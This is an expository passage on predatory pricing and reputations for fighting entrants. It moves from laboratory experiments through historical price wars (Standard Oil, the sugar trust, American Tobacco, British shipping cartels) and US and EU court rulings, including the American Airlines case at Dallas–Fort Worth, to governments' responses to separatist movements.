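In all these experiments, the experimenter offers fighting as one of two options, whereas a real incumbent has to think of it. Isaac and Smith (1985), in *In Search of Predatory Pricing*, found no predatory pricing in a laboratory market where two sellers competed by setting prices. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe a later classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues, who used a simplified version of a market design by Glenn Harrison. The results were mixed, and incumbents reached a monopoly position only some of the time.

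Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that economists still lacked an experimental design that reliably produced predatory pricing. They objected that Jung, Kagel and Levin had simplified the players' choices so drastically that their results were of very limited use outside the laboratory. The objection is fair if the 1994 experiment is taken as evidence of how often companies start price wars, but it matters less if the experiment is used to study whether people understand the value of a reputation once someone has shown them the choices. A seller who can set any price must first notice that losing money now might keep rivals out later, and its rivals must recognise the low price as a warning.

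Incumbents in richer markets can still deter entry. The experiments in *Hunting Unicorns?* put one incumbent against one potential entrant. When no rule restricted pricing, the threat of price cuts after entry discouraged entry and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. But the incumbent lost nothing by carrying out its threat, since a low price was its best response to a rival. It was a strong incumbent in the terms used here, so its success is little evidence of whether a weak one can bluff.

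### Small stakes and student subjects

A fight in these experiments cost very little. Tingley and Walter report an exchange rate of two dollars for 4,000 points, which would make the price of a fight less than five cents. That rate is hard to reconcile with the $18 to $30 that subjects took home, because even a weak incumbent that nobody challenged would have earned only $4.80 over four series of eight entrants. Whichever figure is right, a fight cost only cents, and at that price people may fight for amusement or not bother to think the problem through.

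Larger prizes don't necessarily make people reason better. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 40 years of data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one segment, contestants can find the best strategy by working backwards, but they often failed to do so even with valuable prizes at stake. Contestants have no reputation to build in this segment, so the result is evidence only against the objection that people in the laboratory ignore backward induction because the sums are trivial.

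Expert players follow backward induction in some experiments but not in others. Levitt, List and Sadoff found in *Checkmate* that world-class chess players behaved like students in the centipede game and almost never took the money at once, although backward induction requires it. Many of the same players reasoned backwards correctly in a game where the winner is whoever brings a running total to 100. They could do the induction, but may not have trusted a partner to follow it. Ho and Su mention another experiment in which many chess players took the money at once when they faced equally sophisticated opponents. Even if an incumbent understands Selten's proof, its decision to fight could also depend on how far ahead it thinks its challengers reason.

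Tingley and Walter warn that heads of state may not build reputations just because undergraduates do so in a laboratory. They add that getting into Princeton, like reaching high office, is highly competitive, and that leaders also differ in ability and in what they care about, so some may neglect a reputation worth having, as some students do. This is plausible, but a student who fights doesn't have to persuade a cabinet to accept the loss or explain it to voters. The student also knows exactly how many entrants remain, and every entrant sees the same record and faces the same payoffs. Outside the laboratory, a challenger can decide that the last fight was about something else.

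## What historical price wars show

A fight cost the students in these experiments a few cents. Around 1900, when competition law was weak or absent, the owners of sugar refineries, tobacco factories and shipping lines started price wars that could cost them millions of dollars. Economists have used the surviving price lists, letters and sworn testimony to work out what the owners gained.

### McGee's case against price wars

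Standard Oil was for a long time the usual example of a successful fighter. It was John D. Rockefeller's company, which came to refine most of the oil in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld its break-up in 1911. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie, 2012) describes how the conventional wisdom for decades afterwards was that Standard had used predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive its competitors from the market.

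McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined whether Standard Oil had systematically cut prices to ruin competitors. Aaron Director, of the University of Chicago Law School, had predicted from economic logic alone that it had not. McGee doubted the prediction, but Director's logic impressed him enough to check it.

A company can push down a market price only if it is prepared to serve the customers that the low price attracts. A company with 75 per cent of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if costs are equal it also loses about three times as much. The rivals can close for a while and leave it with all the sales and losses. If some go bankrupt, their plants remain, and somebody will reopen them when the price rises.

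Buying the rivals avoids all this. Monopoly profits start at once, and the buyer can offer up to the value of the extra profit it will make once the rivals are gone. A price war would be better only if it reduced the price of the rivals' plants by more than the war cost. McGee thought this unlikely, since the owners could wait the war out. He suggested that doubters look at what companies had paid for their rivals after alleged price wars.

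He then went through the trial record, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. He looked for evidence about each of the 123 refineries Standard had bought and found hardly any sign that price cuts had forced a sale. The closest case was a war of about two years in Colorado in the early 1890s, which he explained as a quarrel among firms that had agreed to share the market. Independent firms built two refineries in the region in 1905 and 1906, so people there had either forgotten the war or never seen it as an attack on newcomers. Among the small firms that distributed oil, he counted fewer than ten whose sale or disappearance seemed related to local price cuts. Most of the former employees who testified to Standard's ruthlessness had since gone into the oil business themselves and prospered.

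*Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (2007), a re-examination of the same trial record, calls the article's influence on American antitrust policy "astonishing". However, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan report in *Predatory Pricing* that another later study found Standard did use predatory tactics against its rivals, though not necessarily price cuts.

Even if McGee read the record correctly, his comparison omits the effect on later entrants. A price war may discourage them, but a generous purchase encourages them. David Reighard, one of the refiners in McGee's evidence, sold a Pittsburgh refinery to Standard in 1886, built another there the next year, and then sold it along with a third that he was still building in Philadelphia. The last two had cost him between $200,000 and $250,000 each. Standard paid him more than $1.2 million, and he testified that the bonus he asked for was as much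 as he could have made in 15 or 20 years.

McGee took this as a sign that Standard treated its rivals well. It also suggests that an incumbent known for buying out rivals will attract more people who want to sell. Adolph Segal built a sugar refinery that reportedly had too little water and never refined any sugar. He sold it to the American sugar trust in the 1890s for at least $50,000 more than it had cost to build, and in 1901 he began building another.

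### What an incumbent can gain

An incumbent can gain from a price war in three ways, and the historical evidence often fits more than one of them.

A price war may drive a rival out of business. The firm that starts it needs enough money to outlast the rival, which economists call a "long purse", but it doesn't need other potential rivals to be watching. McGee had assumed that an efficient firm under attack could borrow until the war ended. Bolton and colleagues point out that a bank can't tell whether a borrower's profits are falling because of a price war or bad management, so it may stop lending.

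A price war may also make rivals cheaper to buy. An exhausted firm might sell for less because it needs the cash, and a firm that nobody has attacked may do the same if it has watched the war and expects to be next. Suppose such a firm earns *b* a year more than its money would earn elsewhere, and *b* − 1 in a year when the incumbent fights. If it expects a fight with probability *p*, another year in business is worth only *b* − *p*. With *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.25, the fear of a fight halves the premium that the incumbent has to pay. A reputation for fighting can therefore save the incumbent money on acquisitions, even if it never deters an entrant.

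Finally, the war may keep later entrants out. This is the only one of the three effects that the chain-store model predicts directly, and it is by far the hardest to observe.

### Buying rivals cheaply

In *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986), Burns carried out the test that McGee had suggested. He studied the American Tobacco Company, which had bought many of its competitors and fought several price wars, including the "plug war" over chewing tobacco in the mid-1890s. He examined whether the company paid less for its rivals as the number of price wars grew. According to Genesove and Mullin's *Predation and its rate of return* (2006), Burns found that the wars lowered the prices American Tobacco paid both for the firms it had attacked and for others.

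The discount on the others matters most because those firms had not used up their savings in a price war with the company, so fear is a more likely explanation for their low prices than financial exhaustion. Some of them may still have lost money because a nearby war pushed prices down for everyone.

American Tobacco also secretly controlled some of the price-cutters. These "bogus independents" sold at low prices in a rival's territory, and the rival sold out for less because it thought it faced many fierce competitors. In that case the rival feared the state of the market, and it may have had no particular view of how American Tobacco would treat a challenger.

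Burns had measured the savings but did not compare them with the losses from the wars. Genesove and Mullin made that comparison for the sugar trust. The trust was formed in 1887 by a merger of 18 firms that controlled 80 per cent of American refining capacity, and it later became the American Sugar Refining Company. It fought two long price wars. The first began when Claus Spreckels opened a large refinery in Philadelphia at the end of 1889, and it ended in 1892 when the trust bought out Spreckels and three other Philadelphia refiners. The second began in 1898, after the coffee company Arbuckle Brothers and a refiner named Claus Doscher each opened a plant that could produce a million pounds of sugar a day. Arbuckle Brothers stayed in business, but in 1900 Doscher and two smaller refiners merged into a new company, the National, under the control of Henry Havemeyer, the trust's president.

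Sugar refining was a simple process, so its cost is unusually easy to establish. To make 100 pounds of refined sugar, a company needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and spent about 26 cents on everything else. Genesove and Mullin compared these costs with weekly prices and found that the trust had sold below cost for weeks or months at a time. An earlier historian had used yearly averages and missed this.

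McGee was right that a price war hurts the large firm most. In the second war, the trust was giving up about $4 for every $1 it cost its new rivals. It fought anyway, but it would not give up much more than that. It let prices rise in the summer of 1899, when people were buying sugar to preserve fruit and low prices would have cost it more, and cut them again in September.

Genesove and Mullin put the trust's total loss in this war at $21.13 million, compared with what it would have earned at the profit margins of the mid-1890s. They then treated the loss as an investment and calculated the yearly return from each possible gain:

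| Possible gain from the second war | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Cheaper purchase of three refiners, if they would otherwise have expected the margins of the mid-1890s | 19.3% |
| Cheaper purchase of three refiners, if they would otherwise have expected tough competition | 4.4% |
| Slower entry afterwards, counting the National as part of the trust | 10.0% |
| Slower entry afterwards, counting the National as a rival | 3.2% at most |
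| Larger share of sales in a later truce with the remaining rivals | 3.7% at most |

The three refiners accepted about $424,000 a year in guaranteed dividends. Without the war, they could have expected profits of $4.5 million a year at the old margin of 43 cents per 100 pounds, or $1.36 million at the 13 cents that Genesove and Mullin predict under tough competition. The 4.4 per cent figure is probably too low, because it uses the low margin to calculate the refiners' expected profits and the high margin to calculate the trust's losses.

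A price that low makes sense if the refiners expected the trust to keep fighting, as it had for 18 of the previous 22 months. They may also have been short of money, although Genesove and Mullin found no sign of unpaid bills or pressure from creditors. Burns's comparison between victims and bystanders isn't possible here, because all East Coast refiners sold the same product at much the same price, so every war hurt all of them.

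The end of the first war is better evidence that the trust was trying to influence its rivals' beliefs. In 1891 the trust secretly bought 45 per cent of Spreckels's Philadelphia refinery, so it had little reason to keep fighting him. But prices fell again that October and were at or below cost by early 1892, when the three independent refiners in Philadelphia sold out to the trust. They received stock worth $10.81 million, less than two and a half years' profit at pre-war margins. Many of the sellers learned about the secret stake only from testimony in 1912. Genesove and Mullin estimate that the war earned the trust 19.5 per cent a year from the cheap purchases alone.

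Like a weak incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model, the trust had pretended to be tougher than it was. For this to work, the refiners had to believe that it might fight for reasons other than its reputation. Genesove and Mullin admit that this puts them in a "rhetorical bind", since they had just argued that most of the other reasons could not justify the war. They answer that a return of 3 or 4 per cent is too low to explain a price war, but high enough that a rival couldn't rule out that the trust was fighting for it.

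### Whether later entrants stayed away

The trust's record on deterrence is less impressive, although the timing initially seems to fit. Spreckels entered two years after the trust formed, but the trust's share of capacity took seven years to fall below 80 per cent after the first war and about eleven after the second. Genesove and Mullin consider this consistent with a growing reputation. They also found that new rivals added capacity more slowly after the second war, with the yearly increase in daily capacity falling from 613,000 pounds to 347,000.

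The earlier figure includes the two plants that set off the second war. Without them it is roughly 320,000 pounds, so small firms kept entering at about the same pace, while entry on the scale of Arbuckle Brothers and Doscher stopped. The trust may have frightened off other large entrants, but few companies had the money and knowledge to build a refinery that large, and most of the people who entered the industry were former owners who had sold out in 1887, or their brothers or sons. The margin between price and cost also fell, from an average of 43 cents in the mid-1890s to 18.5 cents after 1900, which would have discouraged newcomers even if the trust had never fought anyone.

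The wars also did not show clearly that entry was a mistake, and someone thinking of building a refinery in 1901 could have found reasons in their results to go ahead. In the chain-store model, a deterrable entrant that meets a fight always ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. But Spreckels spent $5 million on his Philadelphia refinery and sold it for about $7.5 million, and the whole venture returned 18.4 per cent a year. The founders of one of the small refineries that the trust took over in 1900 had earned more than 28 per cent a year, because the trust left them alone for nearly five years before the war. Arbuckle Brothers, which refused to sell, made about $675,000 a year from sugar afterwards. Only Doscher lost money, getting $2.24 million for a plant that had cost $4 million, including working capital.

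*Empirical tests for predatory reputation* (Von Hohenbalken and West, 1986), a study of supermarkets in Edmonton, Canada, comes closer to the situation in Selten's game. According to Bolton and colleagues, a leading chain built new shops near those of entrants, apparently just to make the entrants lose money, although its own shops lost money too. Bolton and colleagues count the findings as support for the reputation hypothesis.

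Most people buy their groceries near home, so each neighbourhood is a little like one of Selten's towns. In the sugar industry, by contrast, every price cut hit all the refiners at once. But a new shop is a clearer threat than a price war only if everyone agrees on why the chain built it, and two supermarkets may stand close together because that is where the customers are. A shop also stays open after the fight, so a rival may avoid the neighbourhood simply because it now has too many supermarkets, without concluding anything about how the chain would behave elsewhere.

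### Whom the incumbents fought

British shipping companies of the period ran their main routes as cartels, which they called conferences. Members agreed on prices and sailing schedules and promised customers a rebate, usually 10 per cent, which customers lost if they used an outsider. When a new line appeared on the route, the cartel could admit it or start a price war. It sometimes sent out "fighting ships" to undercut the newcomer at almost any price. Bolton and colleagues describe a cartel in the China trade that sent empty ships to the river port of Hankow to underbid a rival there.

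In *Entry and Predation*, Scott Morton (1997) examined which newcomers these cartels fought. For the working-paper version (1996), she used company histories, letters and shipping registers to reconstruct 47 entries on the routes from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East between 1879 and 1929. Fourteen led to price wars, which she defined as price cuts of more than 20 per cent. A typical war lasted about three months and halved the price of carrying cargo. Six of the 14 newcomers left and eight stayed.

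She then estimated how the chance of a war depended on the newcomer and on the state of trade. A company less than five years old was about 36 per cent more likely to face a price war than an older one. Large companies were less likely to face one, although this result is weaker. The young companies' managers were usually experienced, often with ten years at another line, but they had borrowed from relatives to buy their ships and had little cash in reserve. Scott Morton concluded that the long-purse theory fitted best, because the cartels fought the companies that were easiest to ruin.

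Choosing a weak victim doesn't rule out deterrence, since a cartel that wanted to make an example of somebody might also choose one that was cheaper to beat. But the choice does limit who could learn from the example. A new company with borrowed money would have good reason to worry after seeing a similar one fail, but a large line with ships all over the world could conclude that the cartel attacked companies that couldn't fight back.

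If reputations fade, a cartel should have more need of a new price war the longer it has gone without one. Scott Morton found no significant effect of time since the last war, but there were so few wars that only a strong effect would have shown up. She also notes that a cartel whose reputation was already secure before 1879 would not have needed to renew it. The letters she quotes between cartel members are about the rival they were facing at the time. In one, the members discuss "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates", and they hoped to make Strick's line leave the trade.

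Besides money, an owner's social status may have protected a newcomer. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that the cartels were 40 per cent less likely to prey on entrants with high-status owners. Such owners may have had richer friends to borrow from, or cartel members may have trusted them more to keep an agreement. Neither explanation has much to do with what other entrants would learn.

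Unlike the shipping cartels, American Tobacco preferred to attack its larger rivals. Scott Morton suggests that the difference arose because ships could move to another route, so a cartel had no need to buy out a rival that gave up, while tobacco factories stayed where they were. Large tobacco rivals were the most expensive to buy, so American Tobacco had the most to gain by frightening them. It was also so much bigger than all of them that none could count as a strong opponent.

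The sugar trust ignored small entrants and attacked large ones. It tolerated five small refineries between its two price wars, though in Kreps and Wilson's model tolerating even one would have ended its reputation for fighting. The shipping cartels let in most newcomers without a war and still kept control of their routes for decades. If these incumbents had a reputation, it was for fighting a particular kind of entrant, so the next entrant had to work out whether it was that kind.

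Havemeyer explained the choice to a government commission in 1899. The trust could still pay its dividend while competing with an existing Philadelphia refiner, so it had left that refiner alone. When Spreckels arrived with his enormous capacity, "we either had to fight or make no dividend". A strong incumbent would say this, but Havemeyer was testifying in public, in the middle of the second war, when a weak incumbent would also have wanted its rivals to hear it.

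An incumbent could also limit its losses by cutting prices only where it faced the entrant. When a German shipping line began serving a single South African port in 1894, the cartel cut its prices only for that port, and only on fertiliser and machinery. Match manufacturers in Britain and Canada sold special cheap brands only in an entrant's territory and withdrew them once the entrant had left or sold its business. McGee's calculation, in which the large firm loses three times as much as its rivals, applies to a price cut across a whole market. It matters much less when the incumbent can confine the cut to the entrant's customers, as Selten's chain does by fighting in one town at a time.

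### The entrants who never came

All these studies start with firms that entered, so if deterrence works, they miss the firms it kept out. Suppose 40 shipping companies consider a route, and 30 stay away because they have heard how the cartel treats newcomers. Ten enter, and the cartel fights three of them. A historian will find ten entries and three price wars. The historian would find the same thing if only ten companies had ever been interested and the cartel's reputation had deterred nobody.

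The ten are also unrepresentative. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, remark that if a victim could have foreseen that it would lose a price war, it is hard to see why it was in the market. The firms in the historical record must therefore have misjudged the incumbent, expected to survive or had another reason to enter. Spreckels, for instance, was retaliating against the trust for buying a refinery in California, his home territory. Arbuckle Brothers owned a patented packaging machine and wanted a cheap supply of sugar for it. Such firms are harder to deter than the average potential entrant, so studying them tends to make deterrence look weaker than it was.

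Scott Morton argues that her results don't suffer from this problem, because in her model a newcomer's strength determines both whether it enters and whether the cartel fights it. That may explain which entrants the cartels fought, but not how many other companies might have entered and didn't. She says that nobody can observe those companies. Milgrom and Roberts had already shown why even the fights should be rare.

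Court records leave out still more. Roland Koller examined 23 lawsuits in 1969 and found attempted predation in seven and success in only four. Richard Zerbe and a co-author, Cooper, later looked at a partly overlapping set of 40 cases and found predatory pricing in 27. Bolton and colleagues think both counts are probably too low, because they include only disputes that left a detailed trial record. A company with a strong case may settle. A rival that gives in and raises its prices has no reason to sue, and one that sells out will often sign away its right to sue. Koller's cases also came mostly from the years after 1936, when American law was so hostile to large firms undercutting small local ones that lawyers advised their clients against it. The small number of proven price wars from that period is therefore weak evidence of how often companies would have fought without that advice.

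## How courts have treated the reputation argument

In a lawsuit over a price war, each side can demand the other's internal documents and cost accounts, which historians rarely see. Bolton and colleagues describe a case from Sacramento, California, where the cable television monopoly slashed its prices after a small rival laid cables to 5,000 homes. The rival had $6 million and planned to borrow more to expand across the city, but it signed up only 170 homes and stopped connecting new ones after eight months. The incumbent's files included an assessment of how rich the rival's two main investors were and a memorandum about sending a message to the rival's bankers. The incumbent estimated that keeping the rival out saved it $16.5 million a year and that the campaign cost about $1 million. Even with the $12 million settlement of the rival's lawsuit, the total cost was less than one year's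 savings.

The two sides settled during the trial, so no court ruled on whether the incumbent had broken the law. If one had, it would probably have asked whether the incumbent could earn back its losses, which lawyers call recoupment.

### Prices below cost, and recoupment

The American test comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to sell at a loss for about two decades. The Court found this implausible, because the losses were certain and the later gains were not. It cited a consensus among commentators that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". According to Bolton and colleagues, this consensus rested essentially on McGee's article about Standard Oil and Koller's study of 23 lawsuits. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, had published their reputation models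 four years before the decision.

In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Court required the plaintiff to prove that the defendant had priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a "dangerous probability" of recouping the losses through higher prices later. The plaintiff, the cigarette maker Liggett, had introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes. Brown & Williamson sold its own version below cost for 18 months, until Liggett gave in and raised its price. But Brown & Williamson had 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it could recoup its losses only if its larger competitors also kept their prices high, without any agreement to do so. The Court held that no reasonable jury could find this likely.

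Bolton and colleagues object that the Court never considered whether Brown & Williamson had fought to discourage price cuts on branded cigarettes or price cuts in later years. They concede that nobody had presented the newer economics to the Court. They count 37 reported cases in the six years after the decision, of which defendants won 34 and settled three.

The recoupment requirement fits the chain-store model poorly, because the incumbent doesn't expect to recoup its losses in the town where it fights. In the earlier example with ten entrants, a weak incumbent that fought the first would lose 1 in that market and earn 2 in each of the next six. A court that examined only the first market would find a loss and no later profit. In the other six, the incumbent would profit by keeping its prices where they were, with no entrant to push them down, so a plaintiff would have no price increase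 to point to.

The cost requirement doesn't match the model either, because Selten's chain gives up profit when it fights but could do that without selling below its variable costs.

### American Airlines at Dallas–Fort Worth

In 1999, the US government brought a case that depended on recoupment in other markets. It accused American Airlines of fighting low-cost airlines on four routes from Dallas–Fort Worth airport (DFW) in order to frighten them away from the rest. DFW was American's hub, where many of its passengers changed planes, and American carried about 70 per cent of the passengers who boarded there.

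The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *United States of America vs. AMR Corporation* (2001), described American Airlines' fear of what had happened to Delta in Atlanta. The low-cost airline ValuJet had built a hub there, and American calculated that this was costing Delta, the established airline, $232 million a year in revenue. American estimated that ValuJet spent about half as much as American did to fly one seat one mile. It thought Delta had encouraged ValuJet by failing to respond.

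When low-cost airlines started flying from DFW, American matched their fares, sold more seats at the low fares and, on some routes, added flights. Vanguard began three daily flights to Kansas City in January 1995, when American had eight. By July, American had 14 and Vanguard one, and Vanguard ended its nonstop service in December. Lucero (2003), in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation*, the ruling on the government's appeal, gave these figures for the route to Wichita:

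| | June 1994 to May 1995 | Alleged price war, October to December 1996 | July 1997 to June 1998 | July 1998 to June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fare | $99–108 | $58–61 | $88–102 | $100–123 |
| Passengers a month (to the nearest hundred) | 3,900–5,600 | 10,100–11,000 | 7,000–8,400 | 5,700–8,300 |
| Seats a month (to the nearest hundred) | 21,300–32,100 | 44,800–47,600 | 29,900–33,800 | 25,900–33,800 |

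American's documents show that its managers thought about driving rivals out. According to a manager's notes from a strategy meeting in February 1996, the chief executive, Robert Crandall, said there was "no point to diminish profit" if American was "not going to get them out". According to a memorandum about the Caribbean later that year, the number of seats American offered would probably "send a message to our competitors". The court also found that American had sometimes weighed short-term losses against the benefit of discouraging future entrants.

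Like the British shipping cartels, American chose whom to fight. At first, it decided against a stronger response to the airline SunJet because the cost would have outweighed the benefit. In the year to May 1996, American cut its jet capacity by a quarter on DFW routes where it competed with Southwest, a large and successful low-cost airline.

### Whether the added flights lost money

Ideally, courts would judge a price cut against marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Since company accounts don't record it, courts usually substitute average variable cost, which leaves out costs that don't change with output, such as property taxes. Nobody disputed that American's revenue on each route as a whole exceeded its average variable cost. The government argued that this average hid losses on the added flights, and its economists devised four tests to find them.

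Two tests used an accounting measure that spread nearly all of American's expenses, including those for its flight academy and general advertising, over its routes. Both courts rejected these tests because American would have paid for the academy and advertising with or without the extra flights.

The third test was whether profit on the whole route fell after American added flights. Lucero illustrated his objection with a route that brings in $20.6 million and costs $18 million to run. The airline adds a flight that costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, but revenue from its other flights on the route falls by $600,000. Profit drops from $2.6 million to $2.5 million, even though the new flight brings in twice what it costs.

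An economist would say that the new flight loses $100,000, since it adds only $400,000 to the airline's total revenue. A weak incumbent accepts this kind of loss to protect its reputation. Lucero worried that banning such losses would outlaw nearly every expansion of output and so harm consumers. His concern makes sense for a law meant to keep prices low, but acting on it lets an incumbent legally sacrifice profit to deter entrants, provided it doesn't sell below cost.

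The last test compared the revenue from additional passengers with the costs American would have avoided by not adding the flights. Lucero did not object to the comparison itself, but the cost figures included expenses for ticket agents, ramp workers and security, which American's accounts divided arbitrarily among its flights. The government therefore lost this point because of American's accounting, and no one had shown that the added flights paid for themselves. In its own study of two of the routes in 1997, American had concluded that the extra traffic generally did not make up for the lower fares.

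### Two rulings on reputation

The district judge, Thomas Marten, granted American summary judgment, finding too little in dispute to hold a trial. He could have decided the case on the cost tests alone, but he also rejected the reputation theory, first on the law and then on the facts.

Marten's legal objection was that *Brooke Group* requires a court to look for recoupment in "the relevant market", and the government had defined each route as a separate market. He also saw no way to tell a reputation for predation from a reputation for competing hard within the law. Some low-cost airlines avoided Southwest's routes too, simply because it was a tough competitor. He thought that if a court accepted complaints from rivals in other markets as proof of recoupment, almost any plaintiff could collect such complaints. The government had also claimed that American's reputation gave it an unlawful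 monopoly in dozens of markets where it had not cut prices, but Marten found no court that had accepted such a theory.

Whether a company's toughness is predatory or lawful matters to a judge, but an entrant that expects to lose money will stay out either way. Marten was right that a court can't punish a company for being a formidable competitor. That is a reason to limit liability, but it doesn't show that nobody was deterred.

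His factual objections weakened the theory more. The government's experts could not name one low-cost airline that had stayed off a DFW route because of American's reputation for predation. One of them, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, agreed that surveys of the industry could measure such a reputation, but nobody had done one. The government had only listed the markets where American had at least 60 per cent of the revenue and no low-cost airline was flying. At least six low-cost airlines had started flights at DFW since 1995, but most flew from their own bases elsewhere or to small towns, so their arrival is only weak evidence that American hadn't deterred a rival hub.

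Marten also pointed out that American had not earned back its losses on the four routes. He said that, by the government's estimates, it had lost about $41 million and recovered about a quarter of that. The $41 million appears to count the same losses twice, because it equals the sum of two alternative estimates by the government's economist, Steven Berry. By the larger estimate, American had lost $30.4 million and recovered $5.7 million. That is still a large shortfall, but an incumbent that fights for its reputation expects to lose money on the routes where it fights.

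A small amount of deterrence could have covered the remaining $24.7 million. Suppose a low-cost hub at DFW would have cost American as much revenue as ValuJet's cost Delta, and half of that lost revenue would have been profit. American would then have broken even if its price wars made such a hub about 4 percentage points less likely in each of five years. Berry made similar hypothetical calculations with a 10 per cent reduction, which he chose because ten was "a nice round number". It is hard to see what evidence could have justified any particular figure.

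The appeal court upheld the result in 2003, but on much narrower grounds:

| Question | District court, 2001 | Appeal court, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government shown prices below cost? | No | No |
| Was American entitled to match its rivals' fares even below cost? | Yes | Declined to adopt this defence |
| Was American likely to recoup on the same routes? | No, on the evidence | Not decided |
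| Could recoupment through reputation on other routes count? | No, as a matter of law | Not decided |
| Was there evidence that its reputation had deterred anyone? | No | Not decided |

Lucero acknowledged that economists now considered predation plausible, particularly when a company could fight in one market and recoup its losses in others. He said his court approached the matter with caution, but not "with the incredulity that once prevailed". Because the government had failed to prove prices below cost, he did not need to consider recoupment.

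### A proposed standard of proof

While the case was pending, Bolton and colleagues proposed a way for a plaintiff to prove a reputation strategy. The plaintiff would have to show four things:

1. The incumbent operates in several markets and faces a rival in only some of them, or it expects one entrant after another in the same market.
2. Its reputation reinforces some other predatory strategy, such as exhausting a rival that depends on its bankers.
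3. It pursued the reputation deliberately. Evidence could include a written plan, publicity about a rival's failure, a secret settlement that hid what the fight had cost, or price wars in several markets.
4. Potential entrants saw what happened to the earlier rival. A court could presume this if the whole industry knew.

The plaintiff would also have to prove that the incumbent priced below cost and would probably recoup its losses, but it could count profits in other markets toward that recoupment. The incumbent could defend itself by showing a legitimate business reason for the low prices.

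The second condition excludes the pure chain-store case, in which the incumbent has nothing to deter entrants except their suspicion that it might enjoy fighting. Bolton and colleagues thought a theory of "irrational toughness" would be too easy to allege and too hard to prove. This was a reasonable concession to judges like Marten, but it means even sympathetic lawyers would not ask a court to act on Kreps and Wilson's model alone.

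They illustrate the test with the Bell telephone company in Wisconsin. When a local company entered the Madison market in 1895 at half Bell's price, Bell cut its rates to a quarter of their earlier level and kept them low for 13 years, until the rival sold out for less than its shareholders had invested. Other telephone companies knew about the fight from the press and from one another, and a group that later tried to enter Milwaukee couldn't raise the money. But Bell had also pressured banks not to finance independent companies, and it refused to connect its network to theirs. Either could explain the failure in Milwaukee, even if nobody there feared a price war.

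The fourth condition is also too easy to meet. Bolton and colleagues say that a rival's failure discourages potential entrants even if they do not know why it failed. That is true even when the rival failed because it was badly run. The other conditions would have to distinguish predation from bad management, and the evidence of intent is often ambiguous. For example, American studied its low-cost rivals' balance sheets, but Marten found that it monitored the finances of all its competitors.

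It is also unclear whether the test would have saved the government's case. Bolton and colleagues wanted courts to compare prices with the costs a company could have avoided by not making the extra sales. The government's last cost test attempted this but failed because the accounts didn't isolate those costs.

### The European rule

In the European Union, a plaintiff or regulator doesn't have to prove recoupment, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in *France Télécom* (2009). The leading case is *AKZO* (1991), about a Dutch chemicals company and a much smaller British rival, ECS. Both sold a bleaching agent for flour, and ECS began selling the same chemical to plastics manufacturers, a more important market for AKZO. AKZO threatened to cut its prices to flour mills unless ECS left the plastics market, and later carried out the threat. The Court held that a dominant company's prices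 are abusive if they are below average variable cost, or if they are between average variable cost and average total cost and form part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the Court went further. A shipping cartel with more than 90 per cent of the trade between northern Europe and Zaire had scheduled "fighting ships" to sail close to a new rival's sailing dates, at prices that matched or undercut the rival's, and its members shared the lost revenue. The Court found this abusive although nobody had shown that the prices were below cost. It noted that the cartel could go on charging more wherever the rival wasn't competing. It overturned the members' fines, but only for a procedural reason.

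American had also matched its rivals' fares on a few routes while charging more on others, so European judges might have taken the government's case more seriously. The difference in law doesn't make European judgments better evidence about reputation, however, because a court that doesn't have to decide whether the incumbent will recoup its losses doesn't have to find out whether other competitors were frightened off.

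### The airlines that stayed away

Court records cannot establish how many low-cost airlines would have come to DFW if American had left Vanguard alone. The government compared DFW with other major hubs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, low-cost airlines flying from their own hubs entered 1.0 per cent of DFW's routes a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.2 per cent at the other hubs. But half of that decade came before the alleged price wars, and Southwest already offered low fares from another Dallas airport. Judge Marten added that the figures left out connecting flights.

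The clearest evidence of deterrence concerned JetBlue, a new airline in New York. It thought that three flights a day to DFW would be profitable if American only matched its fares, but not if American also added flights. It expected American to do both, and decided not to enter until it was strong enough to survive. This is close to the calculation an entrant makes in the chain-store model, though JetBlue may have been reacting to American's size rather than to anything it had done in Kansas City or Wichita. Marten gave the evidence no legal weight because the government hadn't claimed that American monopolised that route.

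The same doubt applies to Ryan International, a charter company in Wichita that the government also listed as deterred. In 1999 its owner offered to fly to DFW only if the city covered his costs and paid a fee, because he expected any major airline to "sit on" a newcomer. He had made essentially the same offer in 1994, before the alleged price war in Wichita.

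## What governments do when more challengers are waiting

Separatist movements are easier to study than airlines that considered flying to Dallas–Fort Worth and stayed away, because an ethnic minority can be counted whether or not it ever demands independence. Researchers can list the groups that might challenge a country's government and check whether it treats the first challenger more harshly when the list is long. Milgrom and Roberts's model predicts that it will, because a weak incumbent is more willing to fight when more entrants are still to come.

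### Refusing the first separatists

Barbara Walter, who later ran the Princeton experiment with Tingley, tested this prediction on separatist movements from 1956 to 2002 in *Building Reputation* (2006). She found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and the land those groups might claim was valuable. In her 2009 book, *Reputation and Civil War*, she argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that secession would bring heavy losses, and not to keep those two regions. But Aceh also had large reserves of natural gas, so the government probably had some interest in keeping the region itself.

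*SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, 2018) describes Walter's method. She treated each self-determination movement (SDM) as one case and scored the most that the government ever conceded to it. A score of 0 meant nothing, 1 meant reforms that didn't involve territory, such as language rights or a place in the government, 2 meant regional autonomy and 3 meant independence. She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of possible later challengers. Her model also controlled for the value of the disputed land, the government's military strength, how democratic the country was and how long the movement had lasted.

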